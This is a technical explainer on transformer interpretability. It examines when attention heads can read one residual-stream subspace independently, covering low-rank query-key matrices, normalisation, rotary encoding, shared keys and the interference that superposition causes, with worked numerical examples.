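# When attention can read one subspace of the residual stream on its own

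## The residual stream, attention heads and what it means to read a subspace

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, updates those vectors layer by layer, and uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a trained network performs from its weights and internal activity. Researchers in the field often picture a token's vector as having separate compartments for the token's position in the text, its identity, and whatever earlier layers copied in, so that a component of the network can use one compartment and be unaffected by the others. This picture is sometimes exactly right, but whether it holds in a given model depends on some linear algebra and on the normalisation step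 that comes before most attention layers.

### One vector per token, and a head that reads it

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector for each token the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that entry of the vocabulary; some models add a vector for the token's position at the same point. Every layer then computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so after $L$ layers the stream is a running sum:

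$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \Delta^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta^{(L)}$$

Layers only add to the stream, so information stays there until some layer adds its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Normalisation aside, its coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A "compartment" therefore has to be a subspace, which need not line up with any block of coordinates.

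Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks), which process each token's vector on its own. Each attention layer contains several *heads* that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Suppose one head is updating a token with vector $x$, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the vectors of the tokens the head may draw on. In a language model, these are the token itself and all earlier ones.

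1. The head multiplies by learned matrices to get a query $q = W_Q x$ and, for every candidate token, a key $k_t = W_K y_t$. Queries and keys are short, often 64 or 128 numbers.
2. The dot product of query and key is the *score* of token $t$: $w_t = q^\top k_t = x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the query-key matrix. (Implementations also divide by a constant, which $W_Q$ can absorb.)
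3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one: $a_t = e^{w_t} / \sum_{s} e^{w_s}$.
4. The head computes a value $v_t = W_V y_t$ for each token, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream: $x \to x + W_O \sum_t a_t v_t$.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a disturbance that raises every score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. The matrices that determine where a head attends are separate from those that determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment on attention-only models. If you run the model once, save every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output is a linear function of the input tokens.

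### Subspaces and three kinds of independence

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents by a direction or a small subspace. A *projection* is a linear map that keeps a vector's component in one subspace and discards the rest. The *null space* of a matrix consists of the directions that the matrix maps to zero, so two tokens whose vectors differ only along the null space of $W_K$ get the same key. This null space is large because $W_K$ maps a long vector to a short one. The directions that can affect the key make up the head's *read subspace* on the key side, and the head has another on the query side.

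Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, write a token's vector as a sum of parts, such as $x = x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev-type}}$, and ask when a head can pick out a single part. They use "semantic subspace" for any independent subspace that can fully determine the attention scores. Subspaces are *separable* when a head's attention can depend on one of them and not on the others. Three different properties are called "independence" here or mistaken for it.

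Subspaces are linearly independent when no non-zero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the others. For each subspace, there is then a projection that recovers its part of the vector exactly. Suppose one feature lies along $(1,0)$ in amount $a$ and another along $(1,1)$ in amount $b$, so that $x = (a+b,\ b)$. The dot product of $x$ with $(1,-1)$ is $a$, whatever $b$ is, so the reading is exact even though the features are only 45 degrees apart. But $(1,-1)$ is not the first feature's own direction. Reading with that direction, $(1,0)$, gives $a+b$, which includes interference from the second feature.

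Orthogonality is stricter than linear independence because it requires every vector in one subspace to be at right angles to every vector in the other. A feature can then be read using its own direction. Orthogonal subspaces are always linearly independent, but the converse is false, as the example just given shows.

*Superposition*, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, breaks both properties. If a third feature is added to the same plane along a new direction, no linear reading can isolate any of the three, because the only vector in the plane whose dot product with two of the directions is zero is the zero vector. Elhage and colleagues suspected early on that models would use superposition, because so many neurons share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model,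 the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Statistical independence is a property of data, and it means that knowing one quantity gives no information about another. Orthogonal axes and zero correlation don't guarantee it. For example, if an angle $\theta$ is drawn uniformly at random, the two coordinates of the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ lie along orthogonal axes and have zero correlation, but they are dependent. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1.

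Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove a more general version while developing tests of which human concepts an image classifier depends on. In three or more dimensions, the orthogonality of two directions neither implies nor is implied by the statistical independence of the data's components along them. Points spread evenly over a sphere have dependent components along orthogonal directions, and a specially built distribution of unit vectors has independent components along directions that are not orthogonal. So even if a classifier's weights are orthogonal to the direction for "stripes", its output may still be related to stripes in the images.

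Orthogonal storage also does not determine how heads divide the work. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers that learned to predict sequences with several independent underlying factors. The models represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated them did not have to split up factor by factor, because the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution to each factor.

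### The normalisation step

Two normalisation functions are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean:

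$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and bias. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The two original formulas omit it, but *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, includes it. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that LayerNorm's benefit comes from the rescaling and that the centring contributes little. In their experiments RMSNorm performed about as well and cut running time by 7% to 64%. The original transformer used LayerNorm, and *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) gives Llama, Meta's family of language models, as an example of the switch to RMSNorm.

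LayerNorm and RMSNorm are nearly interchangeable for the question of subspaces. They coincide when the mean and the bias are zero. Subtracting the mean is a linear map that removes one direction, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a mathematically equivalent way to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm wherever LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer. No fixed linear map can reproduce the division that both functions perform. Apart from its gain, RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction and rescales it to length $\sqrt{n}$. Most current models apply such a function to the whole residual vector before an attention layer reads it (*Pre-Norm*). This multiplies every part of the vector by the same scale factor, which depends on the whole vector.

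### The claim of 2021

Elhage and colleagues gave the standard statement of the idea that heads can ignore most of the residual stream. A head's vectors have between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the stream, so each head reads from small subspaces and writes to a small one. They wrote that two heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". Layers can use different subspaces to send different information to different later layers, and that information stays in the stream until something deletes it.

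This is clearly possible for any one pair of heads, but less clearly so for all heads at once. Most of the models in the paper have 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer and a stream of 768 dimensions. If the heads in one layer used all their dimensions without overlap, they would fill the stream (12 × 64 = 768) and leave the next layer no unused dimensions to write to.

The paper's evidence came from a two-layer model. In a figure based on a measure computed from the weights, only one first-layer head fed into the attention of later heads. The authors later found a bug in the library used to make the figure. In the corrected version, that head has the same role, but there is more interaction between heads than in the original, and two of the later heads rely on another first-layer head.

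Elhage and colleagues also set normalisation aside in their analysis, although the models they trained applied LayerNorm at every read from the stream. They reasoned that the centring, gain and bias are fixed linear or affine operations, which one can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. That leaves one number per token, which they treated as a variable reweighting of the paths through the network. They mention that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare, but do not discuss what it means for a head that is supposed to read one subspace and ignore the rest.

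### The induction circuit

The best-known case in which heads seem to need to read one subspace on its own is the *induction circuit*, a pair of heads in successive layers that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the circuit predicts "Potter" next, even if the two words never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the later head, the induction head, by two behaviours. It attends to tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "Potter" and the second "Harry" initially share no information.

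The earlier head supplies the missing link. At every token it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity forward. Position alone is enough for this. Suppose the stream at position $i$ contains the pair $(\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i)$, and suppose $W_{QK}$ rotates this pair by the angle $\omega$ and maps everything else to zero. The score from token $i$ to token $j$ is then

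$$w_{ij} = \cos\big(\omega(i - j - 1)\big)$$

which is largest at $j = i-1$. (A cosine repeats, so a real head needs several frequencies to rule out other matches.) The words at the two positions do not enter the formula. After this step the vector for "Potter" also contains, in a subspace of its own, the fact that the previous token was "Harry".

At the second "Harry", the induction head builds its query from the current token's identity and its keys from the subspace that holds each token's predecessor, so the query matches the key at "Potter". The head then copies the identity of "Potter" into another subspace, which the model uses to make its prediction. Menary and colleagues count four subspaces: position, type, previous type and predicted suffix. If the key at "Potter" also depended on that token's position or identity, the match would become stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated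 to the pattern.

This account of position does not apply to every transformer. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues add position only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the popular rotary method also keeps it out of the residual stream. Position is therefore not one of the stream's subspaces in these models, and the matching step is the cleaner example. Matching also occurs in models much larger than toy ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured, on repeated random sequences, how much attention each head of Llama-3-8B pays to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. About 3% of its 1,024 heads score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. However, these scores describe attention patterns, which do not show which subspaces produced them.

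### What "independently" can mean

Someone who states that a head reads position independently of token identity could be making any of three claims.

One claim is that, with the positional parts held fixed, the score formula gives the same score for every possible value of the other parts. This is a property of the weights and the architecture, so one can check it without running the model on any text.

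Another claim is that token identity carries no information about the score on real text. This can be false even for a head whose formula uses only position. If every text opens with the same start marker, the marker's identity reveals its position, so identity partly predicts the head's scores. Conversely, a token's identity can affect the score without being informative on its own. Suppose the query and key tokens carry random signs $a$ and $b$, set by independent fair coin flips, and the score is $ab$. Knowing $b$ alone doesn't help predict the score, but flipping $b$ always flips the score's sign.

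The remaining claim is that attention stays the same when an experimenter intervenes to change the rest of the vector. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports an intervention of this general type. It took the output of a layer with previous-token heads in a partly trained model and inserted it into a randomly initialised model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Attention in those heads therefore responded to the inserted output, but the patch covered the layer's whole output, so the rise is hard to attribute to one subspace.

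A null result would also be hard to interpret, because softmax can hide a change in the score. With two tokens, reducing the score gap from 10 to 9 lowers the leading token's share of the attention only from 99.995% to 99.988%. The location of the intervention matters too, because changing a part of the stream that the head doesn't read several layers earlier can alter the part it does read, through the layers in between.

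The main question here is whether the score formula ignores part of the vector. If it does, no change to that part at the head's input can alter the score. Neither a lack of correlation on real text nor steady attention under a sample of interventions is enough to establish this.

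## How low-rank query and key matrices select a subspace

If no normalisation step comes first, a single matrix determines whether a head's score formula ignores part of the residual vector, and linear algebra gives an exact condition for this. A model can easily meet that condition for a few subspaces, but not for more than the stream's dimension allows.

### A score is a sum of paired readings

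An attention head with 64-dimensional queries and keys in a 768-dimensional residual stream computes the score $x^\top W_{QK}\, y$. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, but its output depends on $y$ only through the 64 numbers of the key. Its *rank*, the number of dimensions its outputs can fill, is therefore at most 64, so at least 704 dimensions of each token's vector have no effect on the score.

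Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple pieces, shows which dimensions remain:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad x^\top W_{QK}\, y = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot x)(v_i \cdot y), \qquad r \le 64$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive, and the $u_i$ are orthonormal, as are the $v_i$. Each term multiplies the query token's component along $u_i$ by the key token's component along $v_i$. The $u_i$ span the head's read subspace on the query side, and the $v_i$ span the one on the key side.

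In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) call each term a mode and point out that the two sets of directions generally differ. They must differ in an induction head, because the current token's identity and the record of the previous token's identity are in different parts of the stream.

Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $M$, changes the queries and keys but leaves every score the same. The individual coordinates of a query or key therefore have no meaning here, and claims about what a head reads are safest when they are about the product $W_{QK}$.

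### The exact condition for ignoring something

Suppose the query token's vector is $x = a + b$, and the head should use $a$ and ignore $b$. If $b$ changes to $b'$ while $a$ stays fixed, the score of token $t$ changes by $(b'-b)^\top W_{QK}\, y_t$. Softmax cancels a change that is the same for every token, so attention stays the same exactly when

$$(b'-b)^\top W_{QK}\,(y_t - y_s) = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of candidate tokens } s, t$$

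If the differences between candidate vectors span the whole stream, the change $b'-b$ must satisfy $W_{QK}^\top (b'-b) = 0$, which means it lies in the query-side null space. Conversely, any change in this null space leaves every score unchanged, whatever the candidates are.

The condition on the key side is stricter. An experimenter can change the unwanted part of one candidate token by some $\delta$ and leave the other candidates as they are. Only that token's score shifts, by $x^\top W_{QK}\,\delta$, so softmax does not cancel the shift as it would if every score shifted equally. Attention therefore stays the same for every possible $x$ only if $W_{QK}\,\delta = 0$.

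By Theorem 1 of Menary and colleagues, if two heads attend to different subspaces $A$ and $B$, the model has to store its information so that those subspaces are linearly independent. The first head maps everything in $B$ to zero, so if it also responds to every direction in $A$, no non-zero vector can lie in both. With more than two heads, the same argument applies to each subspace and the sum of the others. Whatever neither head uses lies in both null spaces, and Menary and colleagues describe it as a third subspace that carries information to later layers.

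The dimensions of linearly independent subspaces add up to at most the dimension of the stream. A 768-dimensional stream can hold at most 384 separable planes, so a model that stores more features than dimensions cannot meet the condition for all of them.

The theorem assumes that both heads have a finite, non-zero temperature (the number that divides the scores before softmax). At zero temperature, a head attends only to the highest-scoring token, so the scores can change a lot without affecting attention as long as their order stays the same. At infinite temperature, it attends to every token equally, whatever the scores are.

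A head's weights can violate the condition without causing interference in practice, if real residual vectors never vary along the directions that would cause it.

### What softmax cancels

Menary and colleagues write the score as $w_t = y_x \cdot y_t$, where $y_x = W_{QK}^\top x$, so for a given query token the head compares every candidate with one fixed vector. Lengthening $y_x$ multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Like lowering the temperature, this concentrates attention but keeps the candidates in the same order. Interference on the query side can therefore change which token scores highest only if it changes the direction of $y_x$.

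Many implementations add bias vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ to the query and key. The score then has four terms:

$$(W_Q x + b_Q)^\top (W_K y_t + b_K) = x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t + b_K^\top W_Q x + b_Q^\top W_K y_t + b_Q^\top b_K$$

Only the second and fourth terms contain the key bias. Neither contains $y_t$, so both are the same for every candidate and softmax cancels them. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) concluded from this expansion that one can always switch off the key bias without consequence. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved the same result in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and checked it in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation.

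The third term remains and gives each candidate a score based on its own content, regardless of which token is attending. Its reading direction, $W_K^\top b_Q$, lies in the row space of $W_K$, so a query bias can make a head more sensitive to something in the key but cannot make it read a direction that $W_K$ maps to zero. A model without biases can produce the same effect if its residual vectors share a constant component, because $W_Q$ can map that component to a fixed query.

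Cancellation also makes raw scores hard to compare across queries. Adding a constant to all of one query's scores does not change its attention pattern, so a large entry in one query's row may mean less than a small entry in another's. Elhage and colleagues had this problem when they read tables of preferred tokens directly from the weights of one-layer models, and they saw no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

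Sanyal and colleagues build the cancellation into a measure of how much each mode matters. They run a model on sample inputs, record how much the tokens vary along $u_i$ and along $v_i$, and compute

$$I_i = \sigma_i \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u_i \cdot x)\ \mathrm{Var}(v_i \cdot y)}$$

The measure gives a mode with a large singular value a low score if all keys have nearly the same component along $v_i$. This is correct, because the mode then contributes almost the same amount for every candidate. But the measure also gives a mode zero importance if every query has the same non-zero component $c$ along $u_i$, which is wrong when the keys vary. The mode then contributes $\sigma_i c\,(v_i \cdot y_t)$, which differs between candidates, as the query-bias term does, so softmax does not remove it.

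### Linear independence is enough, at a price

Theorem 1 shows that linear independence is necessary. It is also sufficient if the head is wide enough to hold the result of the projection that isolates one subspace, because $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can then include that projection.

The earlier example with features 45 degrees apart worked this way, and a variant of it shows what such a reading costs. Let two features lie along $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of unit length and about 53 degrees apart. A token with amounts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the two has the vector $(\alpha + 0.6\beta,\ 0.8\beta)$. The reader $r = (1, -0.75)$ gives

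$$r \cdot x = \alpha + 0.6\beta - 0.75 \times 0.8\beta = \alpha$$

and sees only the first feature. A head whose key matrix consists of this single row has $f_2$ in its null space.

The reader has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$. If the vector also contains random noise of equal size in every direction, the error in the reading is 1.25 times as large as for a reader of length one. For two unit features at an angle $\theta$, the reader has length $1/\sin\theta$, which is 1.4 at 45 degrees, 5.8 at 10 degrees and 57 at one degree. The theorem applies equally to all these cases because the features are linearly independent in each, but the differences matter in a model whose activations are slightly inexact.

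Orthogonal features avoid the problem, and they make for an easier example with two tokens. Let the first two coordinates of a four-dimensional stream hold position and the last two hold identity:

$$A = (1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 2), \qquad B = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 1,\ 0)$$

The position parts both have length 1, but the identity part of $A$ is twice as long as that of $B$. Let $W_K$ keep only the first two coordinates. The keys are then $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. A query for position $(1, 0)$ gives $A$ a score of 1 and $B$ a score of 0.8. Replacing the identity part of either token with any other vector, however long, doesn't change these scores.

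Softmax turns this gap of 0.2 into attention weights of 55% and 45%. A query vector ten times as long raises the scores to 10 and 8, which increases the larger weight to 88%.

The result depends on the zeros in $W_K$ being exact. Suppose the row that produces the key's first coordinate is $(1, 0, 0, -0.1)$ instead of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The score of $A$ drops to $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, the same as $B$'s. An unintended weight one tenth the size of the intended one removes the preference for $A$, partly because the two scores were already close and partly because the identity of $A$ was large.

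### Why a narrow head can still read too much

A 768 × 768 matrix of full rank maps no vector to zero except the zero vector, so a head with such a matrix could not ignore any direction in the residual stream. Low rank is therefore necessary for a head to read only one subspace. But the 64 dimensions that the head reads may contain other information besides the feature a researcher is studying.

A feature that lies in a random direction relative to the head still falls partly inside the head's read subspace. The squared length of a random unit vector is spread evenly, on average, over the 768 dimensions, so a given 64-dimensional subspace contains an average of $64/768 = 1/12$ of it. The part of the vector inside the subspace therefore has about $\sqrt{1/12}$, or 29%, of the vector's length, and for most random directions the figure is between 26% and 31%. So the head usually picks up more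 than a quarter of an unrelated feature's length, before its own weights stretch or shrink the result. For the head to pick up none of the feature, training has to move either the feature or the read subspace.

The features that pass through the query and key matrices share 64 coordinates. A head that uses only a two-dimensional position signal has 62 dimensions to spare. It can avoid interference from other features if its query-key matrix has rank 2, or if the spare dimensions read from directions in which the residual stream varies little.

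Sanyal and colleagues measured how much of this capacity heads need in practice. They tested RoBERTa-base, among other models, in a version that answers questions by marking a span of text. It has 12 layers and heads of width 64. They dropped the modes that made up 30% of the total importance in its last four layers. The average head kept 29 of its 64 modes, and the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from 83.01 to 82.85. The same cut in the middle four layers lowered F1 to 52.23.

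So some heads evidently leave much of their width unused, at least on this task. But 29 modes are far more than a single feature like position would need, and the experiment doesn't show what information the remaining modes carry.

The measurements also show that singular values alone are a poor guide to which modes to keep. They measure how strongly a head could respond to a direction, which matters less than whether tokens differ along it. On another question-answering dataset, the researchers removed modes from the middle four layers, once by their importance measure and once by singular value. F1 fell from 70.81 to 59.77 with the importance measure and to 20.73 with singular values, even though ranking by singular value kept about ten more modes per head.

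*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) gives evidence for a narrower group, heads that select list items of a requested kind. The paper searched for the parts of $W_{QK}$ that this filtering requires and found low-rank subspaces of the queries and keys, with much of the heads' capacity unused. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) offers a reason to expect such results. If features correspond to directions, a head that detects a certain match between two tokens is testing for one low-dimensional subspace in each. The paper adds that heads vary in function and not all of them fit this description. A small read subspace also does not imply that each singular vector is a feature, because singular vectors are always orthogonal and features need not be.

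### Rotary encoding changes the pairing

Everything so far assumes that one matrix serves for all pairs of positions. Most current language models use *rotary position encoding*, which breaks that assumption. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs turn at different speeds, or frequencies. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the score of token $j$ for a query at position $i$ becomes

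$$w_{ij} = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, y_j$$

Sanyal and colleagues observe that the rotation adds no new read directions. It acts after $W_K$ projects the residual stream, so a direction that $W_K$ maps to zero contributes nothing to the keys at any distance. The rank bound of 64 also holds at every distance.

The distance between the query and key tokens changes which query-side readings multiply which key-side readings. Suppose $W_Q$ puts the query token's feature on the first coordinate of a rotary pair, and $W_K$ puts the key token's matching feature on the first coordinate and an unrelated feature on the second. At distance zero, the unrelated feature contributes nothing to the attention score because the query's second coordinate is zero. If the pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, the angle at a distance of 16 tokens is 1.6 radians, close to a right angle. The matching feature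 then contributes about −3% of its original amount, and the unrelated one contributes at almost full strength.

The exact condition therefore has to hold for the matrix $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$ at every distance that occurs. A feature in the null space of $W_K$ always satisfies it, but a feature that $W_K$ maps to a nonzero key may not, if it leaves the attention score unchanged only because the query is orthogonal to that key. Pairs with a frequency of zero don't rotate, so their readings combine in the same way at all distances. Some models use partial rotary encoding, which sets some of the frequencies to zero.

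Rotary encoding also prevents softmax from cancelling some terms. If all keys have the same component along some key-side direction, the resulting term in the score is constant without rotary encoding but varies with distance when it is used. Sanyal and colleagues describe this term as a positional bias that carries no information about which tokens are where. The key bias can also affect attention for the same reason. When the rotation is applied after the bias, the term $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, b_K$ differs between candidates at different distances, so the proof that the bias is redundant no longer holds.

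Third, under rotary encoding, multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by compensating matrices no longer leaves attention scores unchanged unless the matrices commute with the rotations. This complicates a test by Sanyal and colleagues, who used the unrotated $W_{QK}$ to choose which modes to drop in Llama-2-7B, a model with rotary encoding. Dropping modes in layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.58, while dropping them in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. They take this as a sign that $W_{QK}$ remains a usable guide. However, the paper's replacement matrices express queries and keys in the coordinates of the singular vectors, whereas its error bound requires the rotations to act in the head's original coordinates. Switching coordinates before rotating would change the scores even if no mode were dropped, so the perplexity figures may reflect both the switch and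 the dropped modes.

### Heads that share keys

In the original design, every head has its own $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Storing keys for thousands of earlier tokens takes a lot of memory, and many newer models save some of it by sharing across heads. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the two main ways to do this.

In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads use the same keys and therefore the same $W_K$. Anything $W_K$ maps to zero cannot affect any of these heads' attention scores through the keys. $W_K$ has to preserve whatever any head in the group uses from the keys, so each head must rely more on its query matrix to filter out what it doesn't use.

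The two-token example still works under these conditions. Let the shared $W_K$ keep all four coordinates, so that the keys are $A$ and $B$. A head with the query $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ gives the scores 1 and 0.8 as before. A second head with the query $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ tests for an identity instead and gives the scores 2 and 0. The first head's scores are independent of identity only because its query is zero in the last two coordinates, so its $W_Q$ must produce zeros there for every token that might attend.

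With rotary encoding, the layout of the key also matters. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the same rotations apply to all heads in both grouped-query attention and the original design. In the example, position and identity stay separate if each occupies its own rotary pair, but they would mix as the distance between tokens grew if one pair contained a coordinate of each.

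*Latent attention* goes further. The layer first compresses each token's vector into a shorter latent vector, $c_t = W_D\, y_t$, and computes the keys of all heads from it. (Han and colleagues write their vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the products.) If $W_K^{(g)}$ is the matrix that expands the latent into the keys of group $g$, the main part of the score is

$$q^\top W_K^{(g)} c_t = \big(W_K^{(g)\top} q\big)^\top c_t$$

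Models use the right-hand side when generating text. It converts the query into the latent space once, so the model can store the short $c_t$ for each earlier token instead of a full key.

All heads in a layer share the bottleneck $W_D$. If it sends two features to the same latent direction, no head can separate them, whatever its own matrices are. Han and colleagues ran speed tests on a layer with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, where the latent has 512 dimensions and each group's key has 128. At most four groups could read non-overlapping parts of this latent at full width. Eight groups would need 1,024 dimensions in total, so their read subspaces have to overlap. These models carry rotary encoding in a separate 64-dimensional part of the key, which all heads share and which adds its own term to the score. A feature doesn't affect a head's score only if it drops out of both terms.

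### Values have their own matrix

The conditions on $W_{QK}$ don't cover what a head copies, because $W_V$ can read a completely different subspace. In the two-token example, let $W_V$ keep the two identity coordinates. With attention weights of 55% and 45%, the head's output before $W_O$ is

$$0.55 \times (0, 2) + 0.45 \times (1, 0) = (0.45,\ 1.10)$$

Changing the identity of $A$ to $(0, 3)$ leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the output to $(0.45,\ 1.65)$. The head therefore depends on identity even though its attention does not. An experimenter who looked only at the output could wrongly infer that the attention depends on identity too.

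This division of labour causes errors that Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of small models. A token's value is the same whichever later token attends to it. For example, when one head attends back to "keep", it makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Because the value at "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay", the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. To avoid these errors, what the head copies would have to depend on the attending token, but $W_V$ acts only on the token being attended to.

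## How superposition adds interference to attention scores

A head can ignore a feature completely if the feature's direction lies in the null space of the head's query-key matrix. When a model stores more features than the residual stream has dimensions, a head usually cannot meet this condition for every feature it should ignore, and the remaining features add errors to its attention scores. The size of the errors depends mainly on how many features are active at once and how wide the head is.

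### When exact reading becomes impossible

In the earlier example, a linear reader couldn't isolate any of the three features in a plane. The same problem can arise in a stream of any dimension $d$. Let the features lie along $f_1, \dots, f_n$. If the directions other than $f_1$ span the whole stream, the only reader orthogonal to all of them is $r = 0$, which can't read $f_1$ either. When the directions are in general position, any $d$ of them span the stream, so if it stores $d + 1$ features, a linear reader can't isolate any of them.

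Superposition can leave some features unaffected. If three features lie in a plane and a fourth is at right angles to it, the fourth can be read exactly, even though the four features share three dimensions. In general, a feature can be read exactly if and only if its direction lies outside the span of the others.

The width of the head sets a second, tighter limit. A 768-dimensional stream can hold 768 orthogonal features, but a 64-dimensional key space can hold only 64. If $W_K$ maps more than 64 features to non-zero keys, some of those keys must overlap, so the features can interfere in the attention scores even if they are orthogonal in the stream.

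### The toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. Earlier researchers had speculated about it, and it is closely related to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The networks had to squeeze a list of feature values into a short vector and then reconstruct the list. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model and writes it as

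$$h = Wx, \qquad y = [\,W^\top h + b\,]_+$$

Here $x$ has one entry per feature, $h$ has fewer entries than $x$, and $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature.

In one experiment, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

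Interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. For example, five features can be represented by unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The dot product is 0.31 between neighbouring vectors and −0.81 between non-neighbours. If only one feature is active, with value 1, its own reading is 1 and the other four readings are 0.31 or −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU sets those four false readings to zero.

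If two non-neighbouring features are active, each has a reading of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, while the inactive feature between them has the strongest reading, $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$. Features are rarely active together if each is rarely active. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, at least one other feature is active in 34% of the cases where a given feature is active. If each is active 1% of the time, this falls to 4%.

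Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of almost orthogonal directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. Networks do not always use these extra directions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, a network can keep its features orthogonal if it represents no more of them than it has dimensions. If it represents more, they must overlap, and the network may still leave some features out.

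Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". An especially important difference for attention is that the toy network applies a ReLU to each reading straight away, whereas an attention head first multiplies query readings by key readings and adds up the products, then applies softmax only to the total.

### Errors multiply in the score

Let the query token's vector be $x = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$ and the key token's vector $y = \sum_j \beta_j f_j$. Without normalisation, the score is

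$$x^\top W_{QK}\, y = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \beta_j M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$$

$M_{ij}$ is the score that feature $i$ in the query and feature $j$ in the key produce together. With $p$ active features in the query and $s$ in the key, the sum generally has $ps$ non-zero products. For a head that matches one pair of features, only one of these products is useful, and the rest are interference.

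Suppose a head of width 64 maps each feature to a random unit vector, the same one on the query and key sides. Four features are active in the query and four in each key. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/64. If a key shares no feature with the query, its score is the sum of 16 such products, which has variance $16/64 = 0.25$ and standard deviation 0.5. A key that shares one feature with the query gets 1 from the match, plus interference from the 15 other pairs.

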